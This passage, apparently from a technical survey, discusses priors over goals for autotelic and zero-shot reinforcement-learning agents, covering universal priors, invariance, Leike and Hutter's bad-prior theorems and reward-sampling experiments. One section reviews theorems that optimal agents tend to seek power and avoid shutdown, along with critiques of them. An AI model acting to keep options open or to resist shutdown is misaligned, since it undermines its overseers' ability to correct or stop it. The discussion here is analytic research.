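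White noise is also the unstated prior behind the successor-feature method. For each policy, this method learns the expected discounted total of each state feature. If a reward is a weighted sum of the features, the same weighted sum of these totals gives the policy's value. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* classes the method as reward-free because this training needs no reward. Given a new reward, the agent fits the weights by least squares and acts as if the fitted reward were the true one. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that nothing is lost if the reward is exactly a weighted sum of the features. The implicit prior affects all other rewards.

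For example, suppose the ten spots are in a row with equal shares of the data, and the only feature is position relative to the middle, from −4.5 at spot 1 to +4.5 at spot 10. The reward is 10 at the goal, spot 7, and 0 elsewhere. The best-fitting weight is 1.5/8.25, or about 0.18, so the fitted reward rises steadily to the right and the robot goes to spot 10, where the actual reward is 0.

Under a white-noise prior, this is the best the robot could do. Ollivier proves that the mean of all white-noise rewards with the same weights is exactly the fitted reward, because the part that the features miss averages out to zero. The same behaviour is a mistake under a random goal-reaching prior, because each of the ten goals has a different weight. A weight of 0.18 therefore identifies spot 7 with certainty, and the best policy is to stay there.

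They also call for different features. Ollivier analyses an agent that has a single feature and can reach any state and stay there. For any prior in which rewards are jointly normal, including white noise and the Dirichlet prior, the best feature is zero everywhere except at two states. The robot then checks the reward on two spots and goes to the better one. With ten equally recorded spots and white noise, this earns about 1.8 per step in the long run, against 1.25 with the position feature. Under random goal-reaching, the two-spot feature lets the robot reach only three of the ten goals, because it can identify two goals and has to use one policy for the other eight. The position feature lets it reach all ten.

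"Uninformative" therefore means that the prior uses only the recorded data and no knowledge of the tasks to come. Ollivier does not claim that the priors favour nothing, only that they improve the chances of covering unknown tasks. The paper attributes the narrow features to a possible mismatch between normally distributed rewards and "interesting" ones, and suggests mixing several priors. Someone still has to choose which priors to mix and in what proportions. Frans and colleagues mix equal parts of single-state goals, random linear functions and random neural networks, and test how much the choice of components matters.

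### Uniform over what

The four priors also depend on the behavior that produced the data. Suppose the robot can reach 20 spots in a bedroom and 80 spots of the same size in a hall, and 90% of the recorded states are in the bedroom. Random goal-reaching draws its goals uniformly from the recorded states, so 90% of the goals are in the bedroom. Drawing goals uniformly over floor area would put 20% there, and first picking a room with equal probability would put 50% there.

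White noise reverses the bias. It gives each spot an independent, normally distributed reward with variance 1/ρ(*s*), so rarely recorded spots tend to have larger rewards, positive or negative. If the data are spread evenly within each room, the typical reward size is about 4.7 for a bedroom spot and about 28 for a hall spot, so the best spot is almost certain to be in the hall. With the same recordings, the robot stays mostly in the bedroom under one uninformative prior and nearly always leaves under another.

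Ollivier uses ρ because the agent can estimate these averages from its recordings and because the definitions work in state spaces with no notion of floor area. But an autotelic agent's recordings come from pursuing its own earlier goals. If it draws new targets only from states it has already visited, a hall it has never entered stays outside the support until the robot gets there by accident.

What "uniform" means also depends on which quantity is used to measure the goals, and better data would not settle that choice. Suppose the goals are throws of different lengths, all made at the same angle. Ignoring air resistance, distance is proportional to the square of launch speed. If the designer draws the target distance uniformly from zero to the maximum, a quarter of the throws land within the nearest quarter of the range. If she draws the launch speed uniformly, half of them do. Both procedures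 are uniform, and nothing in the set of goals shows which quantity she should use.

### Results that hold for most relabellings

Some claims about goals seem to need no prior. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take any reward function and consider all the functions produced by rearranging its rewards among the states, which they call its *orbit*. They then ask what is optimal for most functions in the orbit.

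Suppose the robot has to choose between a closet with one spot, where the door locks behind it, and a room with three spots, where it can stay at any of them. The four spots have different rewards, and only the long-run reward matters. Whatever the four values are, the highest is in the closet in 6 of the 24 possible arrangements and in the room in the other 18.

The general proof swaps rewards. If a reward function makes the closet the better choice, swapping the closet's reward with that of one particular spot in the room gives a function that makes the room better. Different starting functions give different results, so at least as many functions favour the room as favour the closet. Turner and colleagues prove this whenever the options after one choice include a copy of the options after the other, given some conditions on how the two sets of states connect. If the agent maximises its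 long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the states or cycles where it could end up. They conclude that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid being switched off, because an agent that is off has only one option left. For a small example with four resting states, one of them shutdown, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share of relabellings that favour avoiding shutdown from one half to three quarters.

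This is the best case for a claim without a prior. If the rewards of different states are independent and have the same distribution, swapping them between states leaves the prior unchanged, so the result holds for that prior without the word "most". With coin flips on the four spots, the room is strictly better than the closet with probability 7/16, the closet is strictly better with probability 1/16, and they tie the other half of the time. Coin flips make all blind policies equal, but they still tilt a robot that can see its rewards towards places with more spots.

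The word "most" also assumes that every member of the orbit counts equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be likelier than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the problem with a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes gives a robber, and adding blackmail and murder as options makes most of the rearrangements criminal. This does not make the person more likely to commit a crime, because their upbringing did not pick a rearrangement at random. The objection is strong against predictions about carefully trained agents but weaker against an agent that draws its goals by shuffling rewards, so how far the theorem applies to an autotelic agent depends on its goal sampler.

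The count also depends on how states are defined. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most relabellings favour entering it. Thorstad suspects that a sophisticated agent would value all of Dreamland much as it values being off, in which case the number of states is not a good guide to behaviour. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner replies to a similar objection by arguing that an analyst cannot split states at will, because the way the agent encodes its observations and actions determines what the states are. On this view, the claim that one outcome is really a million states is a factual claim about the encoding, and usually a false one.

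The reply addresses the objection that the count is arbitrary, but it makes the count depend on the goal interface, which the designer chooses. Suppose the closet contains a dial with ten settings that the robot can turn. If the interface reports the dial's setting, the closet has ten resting states and the room has three, so the best reward is in the closet for 10 out of 13 relabellings. If the interface leaves the dial out, the fraction is again one in four.

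The room's advantage can disappear for goal programs that read the whole record of what the robot did. *MDPs are not subjective* quotes an objector who imagines a state that includes a log of every past action. The possible futures then form a tree with the same number of branches at every point, and every state has equal power. A robot with four actions can produce 4ⁿ different records over the next *n* steps in the locked closet, and as many in the room. If each record can have its own reward, relabelling the rewards favours neither place. Shutdown is still an exception if the record stops growing when the robot is off.

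## Theorems on universal priors over programs

Most of the counts so far run over finite sets. If the designer lets the robot pursue any goal program, the set is infinite, and she can no longer give every goal the same probability. The total would exceed 1 if that probability were above zero, and would be zero otherwise. Every prior over programs therefore favours some of them. Because the probabilities add up to 1, some finite list of goals has at least 99% of the probability, even if every program has a probability above zero.

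She could try to get around this by capping the length, for example by drawing uniformly from all strings of up to 1,000 bits. Just over half of these have exactly 1,000 bits, so the sampler favours long programs, and it never draws one longer than the cap. Or she could drop probabilities and have the robot work through a list, taking goal 1, then goals 1 and 2, then goals 1 to 3, and so on. Every goal comes up repeatedly, but at one goal per second the robot reaches only about the first 25,000 in ten years, so the order of the list acts as a prior.

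### Weighting programs by their length

The standard proposal is to favour short programs. It uses a programming language whose programs are strings of bits, and in which no program is the beginning of another. A program is drawn by tossing a fair coin for each bit until the bits form a complete program, so a particular program of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ. These probabilities add up to at most 1, because no sequence of tosses can begin with two different programs.

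The *reference machine* is the programming language or universal Turing machine relative to which one measures the length of programs. A machine is universal if it can run the programs of every other machine once it has a suitable translator. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an item *x* relative to a reference machine *U* is the length of the shortest program that makes *U* produce *x*:

K_U(*x*) = min { length of *p* : U(*p*) = *x* }

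The Kolmogorov complexity of a goal is the length of the shortest program that computes its reward function. In a room with 1,000 spots, a short program can assign a reward of 1 to every seventh spot and 0 to the rest, but a reward function chosen by tossing a coin for each spot almost never has a short program.

A *universal prior* gives every computable item some positive probability. The best-known example assigns *x* the weight 2^(−K_U(*x*)), so each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A related measure, *algorithmic probability*, adds up 2^(−length) over all the programs that produce *x*, which is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses produces *x*. Müller explains in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* that the two differ by at most a constant factor for finite strings.

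No program can compute K_U for every item. To confirm that a 40-bit program is the shortest for its goal, you would need to know what all the shorter programs do, and some of them never finish. Sampling is still possible, because generating a program by coin tosses doesn't require knowing how probable the result is. Some experiments draw tasks from real programming languages in much this way.

### The invariance theorem and its constant

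The definition depends on *U*, and the usual defence of it is the *invariance theorem*. For any two universal machines *U* and *V* there is a constant *c* such that, for every item *x*,

|K_U(*x*) − K_V(*x*)| ≤ *c*

To prove this, let *q* be a translator that enables *V* to run programs written for *U*. If *p* is the shortest program for *x* on *U*, then *q* followed by *p* produces *x* on *V*, so K_V(*x*) is at most K_U(*x*) plus the length of *q*. The same argument works with *U* and *V* swapped, and *c* is the length of the longer translator.

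The constant is the same for every item, but it can be large. Suppose each of the two translators is 200 bits long, which is the length of 25 characters of ordinary text and far shorter than a real interpreter. A goal's complexity could then differ by 200 bits between the two languages, which changes its weight by a factor of 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. Under the theorem, one language could give a goal a weight of one half and the other a weight of about 10⁻⁶⁰, so the robot with the second language would in practice never draw it.

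Invariance is useful for long items. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains that if two machines stay fixed while a sequence grows, its complexity per symbol becomes the same on both. If the sequence stays fixed instead, a different choice of machines can make the difference in complexity "literally anything". Goals are closer to the second case. In the 20-symbol vocabulary described earlier, the two-landings goal takes 12 symbols, or about 52 bits, so a constant of 200 bits would be much larger than the goal's own length.

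Müller gives an extreme example in which *s* is the result of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, *s* almost certainly has no short program, and its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine reads the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, it prints *s* and stops. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the input as the ordinary machine would. The second machine is universal, since it can run any ordinary program with one extra bit of input, but it gives *s* a probability above one half.

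### Any goal can have almost all the probability

Müller's example is a case of a general construction. Let *w* be any universal prior over goals, *g* any goal, and ε a number between 0 and 1, such as a thousandth. Define a new prior that gives a goal *h* the probability

w′(*h*) = (1 − ε) · [*h* = *g*] + ε · w(*h*)

where the square bracket is 1 if *h* is *g* and 0 otherwise. The total is at most (1 − ε) + ε = 1, so this is a legitimate prior. Every goal other than *g* has the weight ε · w(*h*), which is above zero because w(*h*) is, so the prior is still universal. And *g* has a probability of at least 1 − ε. Müller's second machine is this mixture with ε equal to one half and *s* in the place of *g*.

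Suppose that *g* is "be at spot 3", ε is one billionth, and the robot draws one goal per second for ten years. Although its prior gives every goal a positive probability, the chance that all of its roughly 316 million draws are "be at spot 3" is at least about 73%.

Any computable distribution ρ can replace the single goal, such as the ten-sided die or a language model that writes goals. The mixture (1 − ε)ρ + εw is universal, and the probability it gives to any set of goals differs from ρ's by at most ε. So every computable sampler is arbitrarily close to some universal prior. If we know only that a robot draws its goals from a universal prior, we know nothing about which goals it will draw in its first ten years.

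Restricting the priors to those a computer can approximate doesn't help. If a program can compute ever better lower bounds on *w*, as it can for 2^(−K), a program can do the same for w′, as long as ε is rational.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use the same step as a lemma, but for environments instead of goals. An environment takes an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, and a *universal mixture* ξ is the average of all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. They prove that, for any environment ρ in the class, *q*ξ + *q*′ρ is also a universal mixture if *q* > 0, *q*′ ≥ 0 and *q* + *q*′ ≤ 1. The proof takes one line, as it does for goals.

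### Bad priors for an agent that maximises reward

Leike and Hutter use this lemma to prove theorems about AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior over computable environments, updates it on its observations, and always chooses the action with the highest expected total of future rewards. No computer can run it exactly, but researchers use it as a theoretical standard for a perfectly general learner. Leike and Hutter asked how a bad choice of reference machine affects AIXI.

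Their *indifference prior* makes every action look equally good. For an agent that has two actions, 0 and 1, and cares only about its first *m* steps, the reference machine treats the first *m* bits of every program as a scrambling key, one bit per step. If the key bit is 1, the environment receives the other action instead of the one the agent chose. With *m* = 3, playing 101 under the key 011 has the same effect as playing 110 under the key 000. All eight keys are equally likely, so whatever the agent plays, the environment receives each of the eight action sequences with equal probability. The agent therefore expects the same rewards from every policy, and its behaviour depends on how it breaks ties. The tie under coin-flip rewards ended once the robot could see the rewards, but this one lasts for all *m* steps, because what the agent learns about one key bit does not help it with the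 next.

The *dogmatic prior* makes the agent follow a policy of someone else's choosing. Let π be any computable policy, for example walking in circles round the room. Let ν be an environment that behaves exactly like the universal mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, and pays a reward of 0 for ever after its first departure. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. Their prior is ½ν + (ε/2)ξ, which is universal by the lemma. The argument then goes as follows, with total rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

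1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no observation favours either. The weight of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε) and that of ξ at ε/(1 + ε).
2. If the agent departs from π, it expects nothing from ν and at most 1 from ξ, so the expected value of departing is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
3. If it keeps to π, it expects whatever ξ predicts for π. As long as this is more than ε, keeping to π is the only optimal action.

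With ε = 0.01, the agent walks in circles as long as it expects this to earn more than 1% of the maximum possible reward. It never learns that the threat is empty, because it would have to leave the circle to find out. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. A dogmatic prior can make it follow a policy that predicts only every third bit correctly, although random guessing would get half of them right. The threat works only on an agent that looks ahead, since an agent that cares only about the next reward predicts the sequence well under any universal prior.

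These results have consequences for a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its performance in all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ_ν 2^(−K(ν)) · *V*(π, ν)

Here *V*(π, ν) is the reward that π earns on average in environment ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. By construction, AIXI has the highest possible score if the agent and the measure use the same reference machine. Leike and Hutter show what can happen if they don't:

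- An AIXI with a suitable dogmatic prior scores as close as one likes to the minimum on the original measure.
- For a fixed AIXI, there is a version of the measure on which it scores at most ε while the best policy scores at least 1 − ε. The proof gives nearly all the weight to an environment that punishes AIXI's first action for ever and rewards any other first action for ever.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, there is a version of the measure on which it scores within ε of the maximum.

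Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, which depends on the choice of machine. They also compared policies without weights, counting one policy as better than another only if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. By that standard no policy is better than any other, because wherever two policies first differ, one computable environment rewards the first forever and gives the second nothing, and another does the reverse.

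These theorems all concern an agent seeking reward in an unknown environment. An autotelic agent knows which goal it has drawn, so applying the theorems to the choice of goals is an inference, and only part of it is safe. The mixing step carries over in full because it is arithmetic on weights, whatever the weights are attached to. The results on the indifference and dogmatic priors don't carry over directly, because these priors work through the agent's expectations about its actions, and a sampler that only draws goals has no such expectations. These results show how badly a universal prior can turn out when an agent's actions depend on it, which is weaker than a theorem about goals.

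### Looking for a natural machine

The machines in these proofs are contrived. One could insist on a natural machine instead, but "natural" is hard to define without relying on taste. Müller's 2010 paper is the most thorough attempt at a definition, and it starts from the idea that unnatural computers should be hard to imitate. For example, the machine that prints *s* turns into the ordinary machine as soon as it reads a 1, but the ordinary machine must read about a million bits before it can behave like the machine that prints *s*.

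Müller turned this into a random walk. It starts at a universal computer, which reads one random bit. The computer together with that bit counts as a new computer, and if the new one is still universal, the walk moves to it and repeats the step. If the share of time spent at each computer settled to a fixed value, those shares would form a probability distribution over computers that didn't depend on the starting point. Averaging over this distribution would give each string a probability that didn't depend on the choice of machine.

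Müller proves that the walk does not settle by constructing an endless chain of universal computers in which the *i*th turns into the next with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. A walk that starts at the beginning of the chain has at least a 28% chance of following it forever and never returning. A second proof uses computable permutations of the outputs, which rename each string as another. Renaming leaves the set of all universal computers unchanged, so a string and its new name would need to have the same probability. Each string can be renamed as infinitely many others, which would all have equal probabilities, and this is impossible for the same reason as a uniform distribution over all programs.

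Some smaller sets of computers have a settled distribution. But if one set has it, so does the set you get by renaming all its outputs, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer either. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail. The theorems cover only the random walk, and the wider claim rests on an argument that any method will face the same ambiguity. That argument is strong against criteria that treat renamed computers alike. In the robot's room, suppose "be at spot 3" is short in one language and "land the ball twice" is long. Renaming the outputs can give a second language in which the lengths are swapped. The second language's built-in operations seem odd only to someone who already finds the first goal simpler.

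A designer could look outside mathematics for a reference machine. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (Özkural, 2015) proposes the physical universe, so that the complexity of a message is the volume of the smallest physical device that could emit it. This is objective in the sense that nobody chooses the laws of physics. But the paper also offers versions based on energy and on action (energy multiplied by time), which need not rank messages in the same order. Özkural adds that science does not yet have a complete description of computation at the lowest level, and that problems at everyday scales would also need a store of prior information, which someone would have to supply. According to Özkural, Ray Solomonoff, who invented algorithmic probability, had found an objective machine himself but rejected it because it contained no prior information. Solomonoff thought the subjective element desirable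 and necessary.

Another option is to require a machine with few internal states and few symbols. Such a machine has no room for a million-bit string, so this rules out Müller's example. But the requirement doesn't determine which small machine to use, and it offers little protection against bias towards a goal that is itself short. Researchers usually fix an arbitrary universal machine and define everything relative to it, as *Law without law* (2017) does when it tries to derive features of physics from algorithmic probability.

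### Requiring short translators

A designer could fix a reasonable language and accept only machines with short translators to and from it. Leike and Hutter calculated the translator lengths for their bad machines. To run ordinary programs, the machine behind the indifference prior needs *m* extra bits, where *m* is the agent's lifetime in steps, so a limit of 200 bits excludes it if the lifetime is 1,000 steps. The machine behind the dogmatic prior needs only log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits if ε is 0.01. The translator in the other direction has to describe the ordinary machine, the policy π and the number ε. The limit therefore excludes dogmas that are complicated to state, but a dogma with a simple policy, such as walking in circles, could fall within it.

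The same thing happens with goals. If translators are limited to *c* bits, no weight can differ from its value in the chosen language by more than a factor of 2ᶜ. In the robot's chosen language, the two-landings goal has a probability of about 2⁻⁵². A 52-bit limit therefore allows a prior that draws this goal almost every time, while a 10-bit limit allows a probability of at most about one in four trillion.

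So a strict limit does pin the prior down, but only relative to the language the designer chose as the standard. Leike and Hutter also object that the requirement only moves the choice to the reference machine. The limit is useful to a designer who already has reasons to prefer one language, because it prevents anyone from introducing a large bias afterwards.

### How data correct a prior in prediction

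Statisticians have a better reply when the prior is about facts, because evidence can correct it. Suppose a forecaster predicts each day whether a lamp will be on or off, and her prior gives "the lamp will always be on" a probability of all but one billionth. The first time the lamp is off, the probability of this hypothesis drops to zero. After she rescales the rest, her probabilities are exactly what they would have been if she had never favoured it.

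Hypotheses that predict probabilities take longer to fail, but there is a general guarantee. Measure a forecaster's loss on each observation as −log₂ of the probability that she gave to what actually happened. Sterkenburg shows that if she mixes a set of hypotheses with weights w(*i*), then on every possible sequence

her total loss − total loss of hypothesis *i* ≤ −log₂ w(*i*)

This follows because the mixture gives any sequence at least w(*i*) times the probability that hypothesis *i* gives it. If the best hypothesis starts with a weight of 2⁻²⁰⁰, the forecaster's total log loss is at most 200 bits more than that hypothesis's, however long the sequence. Over a million observations, that is at most 0.0002 bits per observation. The factor of 10⁶⁰ that ruled out a goal barely affects a forecaster's average loss over a long sequence.

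The guarantee holds for any weights above zero, whether or not they favour simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg makes this point against the view that the universal prior justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations. These predictors are reliable because they exclude no hypothesis. Sterkenburg also reports a theorem that varying the machine gives the same set of priors over sequences as varying the weights in a mixture.

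Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, examines how far evidence can make the choice of universal prior harmless. Different universal priors over sequences agree about which events have probability zero, so by a classic theorem their forecasts converge with probability 1. However, the theorem doesn't specify how soon. After ten zeros in a row, the prior defined by one universal machine makes another zero likely, while the prior defined by a different machine makes a one likely, depending on which operations each machine treats as basic. Both forecasts are consistent with the theorem.

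Neth mainly argues that the defence also fails for any forecaster we could build. A universal prior is not computable, so a real system has to use a computable approximation. Any computable forecaster gives probability zero to some computable sequence, by a diagonal argument like the one for scoring rules. Two approximations can rule out different sequences, and then they are no longer certain to converge. They may even move towards complete disagreement as they see the same evidence. One can avoid this by allowing only approximations that rule out the same things, but that is a substantive assumption of the kind a universal prior was supposed to make unnecessary.

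An agent that acts is at a disadvantage to a forecaster because it sees only the results of its own actions. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy correctly, even under a dogmatic prior, but it may never learn what other policies would have earned. Leike and Hutter attribute this to a lack of exploration, which preserves the agent's initial biases. They point to the agent BayesExp, which explores more and in the long run does as well as possible on average, whatever the reference machine. However, BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

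### Whether anything corrects a prior over goals

When an agent invents goals, there is no fact for the prior to be wrong about. "The lamp will always be on" is false once the lamp goes off. "Keep the lamp on" is not false then, and the robot has merely failed at it so far. The difference also shows in the formulas for updating the weights after some experience *x*:

in prediction: new weight of hypothesis *i* ∝ w(*i*) · (probability that *i* gave to *x*)
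for goals: new weight of goal *g* ∝ w(*g*) · *f*(*g*, *x*)

In prediction, the second factor comes from the hypothesis, but for goals somebody has to supply the function *f*, because the scoring rule of *g* does not determine it. A high score could be a reason to pursue the goal again, because the robot is good at it, or to drop it, because there is nothing left to learn.

Still, a sensible *f* can correct a very lopsided prior. Suppose the sampler halves a goal's weight each time the robot pursues it and learns nothing new. If "be at spot 3" starts with all but a billionth of the probability, 30 fruitless attempts bring its weight below that of all the other goals combined. The same rule effectively removes impossible goals, like being at spot 11 in a room with ten spots, so the robot's experience corrects the prior without the designer having to know in advance which goals are impossible.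 This is the best argument that a lopsided start doesn't matter, and the mixture derivation doesn't refute it, because that derivation assumes the sampler never changes its weights.

The correction has limits. Once the robot stops making progress on spot 3, the other goals are sampled in proportion to *w*, so the choice of language matters again. Before the two-landings goal becomes a likely draw, the sampler may have to lower the odds of every goal that starts with a higher weight, possibly as many as four thousand trillion of them. Transferring credit from one landing to two would speed this up, but it requires a rule for which goals are related. Such a rule might compare the text of the programs or the movements they require, and the two choices would lead the robot to practise different goals. Dropping goals for lack of progress can also eliminate goals that need long preparation.

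More exploration, the remedy for an agent that acts, is also harder to apply to a goal sampler. A robot with four actions can always pick one uniformly at random, but no uniform distribution exists over infinitely many goals, so the sampler needs a second prior for exploration.

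## Experiments that change the distribution of training rewards

The choice of prior would matter little if an agent learned much the same skills from any reasonable distribution of goals. Zero-shot reinforcement learning is a good setting for testing this, because researchers can change the training rewards and keep everything else the same.

### Training for rewards that nobody has specified yet

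A zero-shot agent learns from recordings of movement that contain no rewards, and must then act well on any new reward function without further practice or planning. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2022) compares its score with that of an agent trained on the same recordings for that one reward. With good recordings, the strongest zero-shot method reached 85% of the other agent's score.

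No practical agent can work out the best policy for every reward function in advance. Even in the robot's room, with ten spots and rewards from 0 to 1 in steps of a tenth, there are 11¹⁰ reward functions, or about 26 billion. The agent has to learn from a sample of these functions and generalise to the rest, so someone has to choose how to draw it.

Most methods describe a reward function by a *task vector*. A network turns each state *s* into a list of *d* numbers, its features φ(*s*), and the task vector *z* is a list of *d* weights:

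*R_z*(*s*) = φ₁(*s*) · *z*₁ + … + φ_d(*s*) · *z*_d

In training, the agent practises on many vectors *z* and learns a policy that takes *z* as an extra input. Given a new reward, it fits *z* to that reward by least squares, as in the successor-feature method, and follows the matching policy. The forward-backward method, which performed best in the tests by Touati and colleagues, learns the features together with a prediction of which states each policy will visit. In theory it can handle any reward function, but when *z* has *d* numbers, its policies are exactly optimal only for a *d*-dimensional family of rewards, and *d* is often 50.

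This arrangement suits a controlled experiment because the experimenter can change how often each task vector comes up in training while keeping the set of possible vectors, the recordings, the networks and the test tasks fixed.

### Encoding a reward function from examples

Frans and colleagues took an earlier step with a method that they call Functional Reward Encoding. It does not require rewards to be weighted sums of features. Instead, a network learns to compress a reward function of any shape into a short code:

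1. Draw a random reward function from the prior and 32 states from the recordings, and compute the reward at each state.
2. Feed the 32 pairs of state and reward to an encoder network, which turns them into a code *z*.
3. Feed *z* and eight other states to a decoder network, which predicts the rewards at those states.
4. Adjust both networks to reduce the squared error of the predictions, plus a small penalty on the amount of information in the code.
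5. Once the encoder has settled, freeze it and train a policy that takes *z* as an extra input, using rewards from the same prior.

The decoder can succeed only if rewards at some states carry information about rewards at others. Under coin-flip rewards they carry none, and Frans and colleagues cite the no-free-lunch theorem as their reason for avoiding completely random functions. Their alternative is the equal mixture of three families mentioned earlier:

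- *Goal-reaching rewards* give −1 at every step until the agent reaches a state taken from the recordings.
- *Random linear rewards* are weighted sums of the state variables. The weights are random numbers between −1 and 1, and each has a 90% chance of being reset to zero, which favours simple functions.
- *Random neural networks* have two layers and random weights, with the output clipped to lie between −1 and 1.

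They tested the agent on a four-legged robot in a maze, two simulated runners called the walker and the cheetah, and a robot arm in a kitchen. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 57 over all tasks, compared with 24 for the forward-backward method and 18 for successor features. It needed only 32 examples of each new reward, while the other two methods received 5,120.

This gap can't be attributed entirely to the prior, because the methods also differ in their networks and learning algorithms. The gap also depends on the test tasks. The overall score averages three environments, and in the kitchen the forward-backward method scored 3 while Functional Reward Encoding scored 66. For the two runners, Functional Reward Encoding did better when the task was to reach a target posture, averaging 76 to the forward-backward method's 29.5. The forward-backward method did better when the task was to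 move at a given speed, with 57.5 to 27.

### Training on one, two or three families

A cleaner comparison keeps the method and maze fixed and changes only the families of training rewards. Every agent had the same total amount of training, so the agent trained on all three families saw a third as many goal-reaching rewards as the agent trained only on goal-reaching rewards.

| Training rewards | Reach a target | Move in a direction | Random noise rewards | Follow a path | Average |
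|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three families | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |
| Goals and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| Goals and networks | 52.0 | 5.1 | 19.7 | 58.6 | 33.8 |
| Linear and networks | 8.0 | 47.9 | 14.8 | 58.5 | 32.3 |
| Linear only | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Goals only | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Networks only | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |

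The distribution of training rewards clearly matters. The agent trained only on goals was the best at reaching targets but almost useless at moving in a set direction, while the agent trained only on linear rewards had the opposite strengths. Frans and colleagues conclude that performance improves smoothly as the training rewards become more diverse. But adding neural-network rewards to the other two families raised the average only from 46.9 to 47.3, much less than the variation of about seven points between runs.

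The agent that trained only on the neural networks had the lowest average, although they are the most general family. A large enough network can approximate any reward function, but these had only 32 hidden units. In this experiment, training on rewards that resembled the test tasks helped more than training on the broadest family.

A designer who knows something about the test tasks can therefore extend the training mixture with rewards that reflect this knowledge. Frans and colleagues added random functions that depend only on the robot's position or only on its velocity, and the agent's scores rose without any change to the algorithm. The setup already used some knowledge of the tests in other ways. The speed tasks for the walker and the cheetah depend on quantities such as forward speed and torso height, so Frans and colleagues added these to the encoder's input, which extended the goal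 interface to cover what the tests would measure. In the maze they left the robot's position out of the linear rewards, because its large numerical range made training unstable.

Frans and colleagues list the prior among the method's limitations. They call it hand-specified and "somewhat ad hoc", and say it is unclear whether an optimal, general choice exists.

### Why uniform task vectors give a weak signal

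The agents in the maze differed in which rewards they trained on as well as in how likely each reward was, since the agent that trained only on goals never saw a linear reward. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, separate these two differences by returning to task vectors. They report that most existing algorithms draw *z* uniformly from the unit sphere. Because training also pushes the features to be uncorrelated, this is close to sampling from the white-noise prior, restricted to rewards that the features can express. They argue that uniform sampling slows learning, even though it looks like the least biased choice.

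As in the successor-feature method, the return of a policy π on task *z* is the weighted sum ψ^π · *z*, where ψ^π lists the policy's average discounted total of each feature. An agent can tell good policies from bad ones only if their returns differ, so Bendib and colleagues measure the variance of the return across policies. If Σ is the covariance matrix of ψ^π over all policies, the variance for task *z* is *z*ᵀΣ*z*. A random unit vector has, on average, 1/*d* of its squared length in each direction, so the average over tasks is:

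average variance = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d) / *d*

Here λ₁ to λ_d are the eigenvalues of Σ, which measure how much policies differ along each of *d* perpendicular directions.

Suppose policies differ in only five directions, with a variance of 1 in each. In 50 dimensions the average variance is 5/50 = 0.1, and in 500 dimensions it is 5/500 = 0.01. If the sampler drew unit vectors only from those five directions, the average would be 1 in both cases.

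Bendib and colleagues prove that the average variance goes to zero as *d* grows, an effect they call signal dilution. The proof assumes that each added feature captures less variation in behaviour than the last, because adding features does not make the environment more complicated. To check the result on real recordings, they trained features of 5 to 1,000 dimensions and estimated the average variance from random stretches of movement. It fell rapidly in every environment.

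Part of the shrinkage comes from giving every task vector a length of 1. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the common practice of drawing *z* from a sphere of radius √*d*, which multiplies the variance by *d* and cancels the division by *d*. But longer vectors also magnify the agent's errors by the same factor. On average, only 1% of a random vector's squared length falls in the five useful directions out of 500, whatever its length.

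In the example, the other 495 directions add the same amount to every policy's return, so the best policy depends only on the five useful components of *z*, which still point in a uniformly random direction. A perfect learner would therefore acquire the same repertoire with 500 dimensions as with five. Real learners make errors, however, and these can hide small differences between policies. The uniform prior here makes goals hard to learn, even though they call for the same variety of behaviour.

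### Tasks built from recorded behaviour

Bendib and colleagues replace the uniform draw with *behavioural task sampling*, which bases the draw on the recordings. They cut 10,000 stretches of random length out of the recordings, add up the discounted features along each stretch, and scale the sum to length 1. This gives the task vector on which that stretch scores highest. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a smooth distribution made of bell-shaped clusters, to the 10,000 vectors and draw training tasks from it.

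For example, if the robot's room has one feature per spot and a recorded stretch spends three steps on spot 7 and then four on spot 8, the feature totals are 3 and 4, ignoring discounting. Dividing the vector of totals by its length, 5, gives a task with a reward of 0.6 per step on spot 7, 0.8 on spot 8 and 0 elsewhere. The best policy is to go to spot 8 and stay there, so the recorded stretch is not optimal for the task it generates.

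A Gaussian mixture gives some probability to every region of the space, so the new sampler can still draw any task vector that the old one could. Because the experiment changes only the probabilities of task vectors, it is the closest thing in this literature to a direct test of whether the prior matters.

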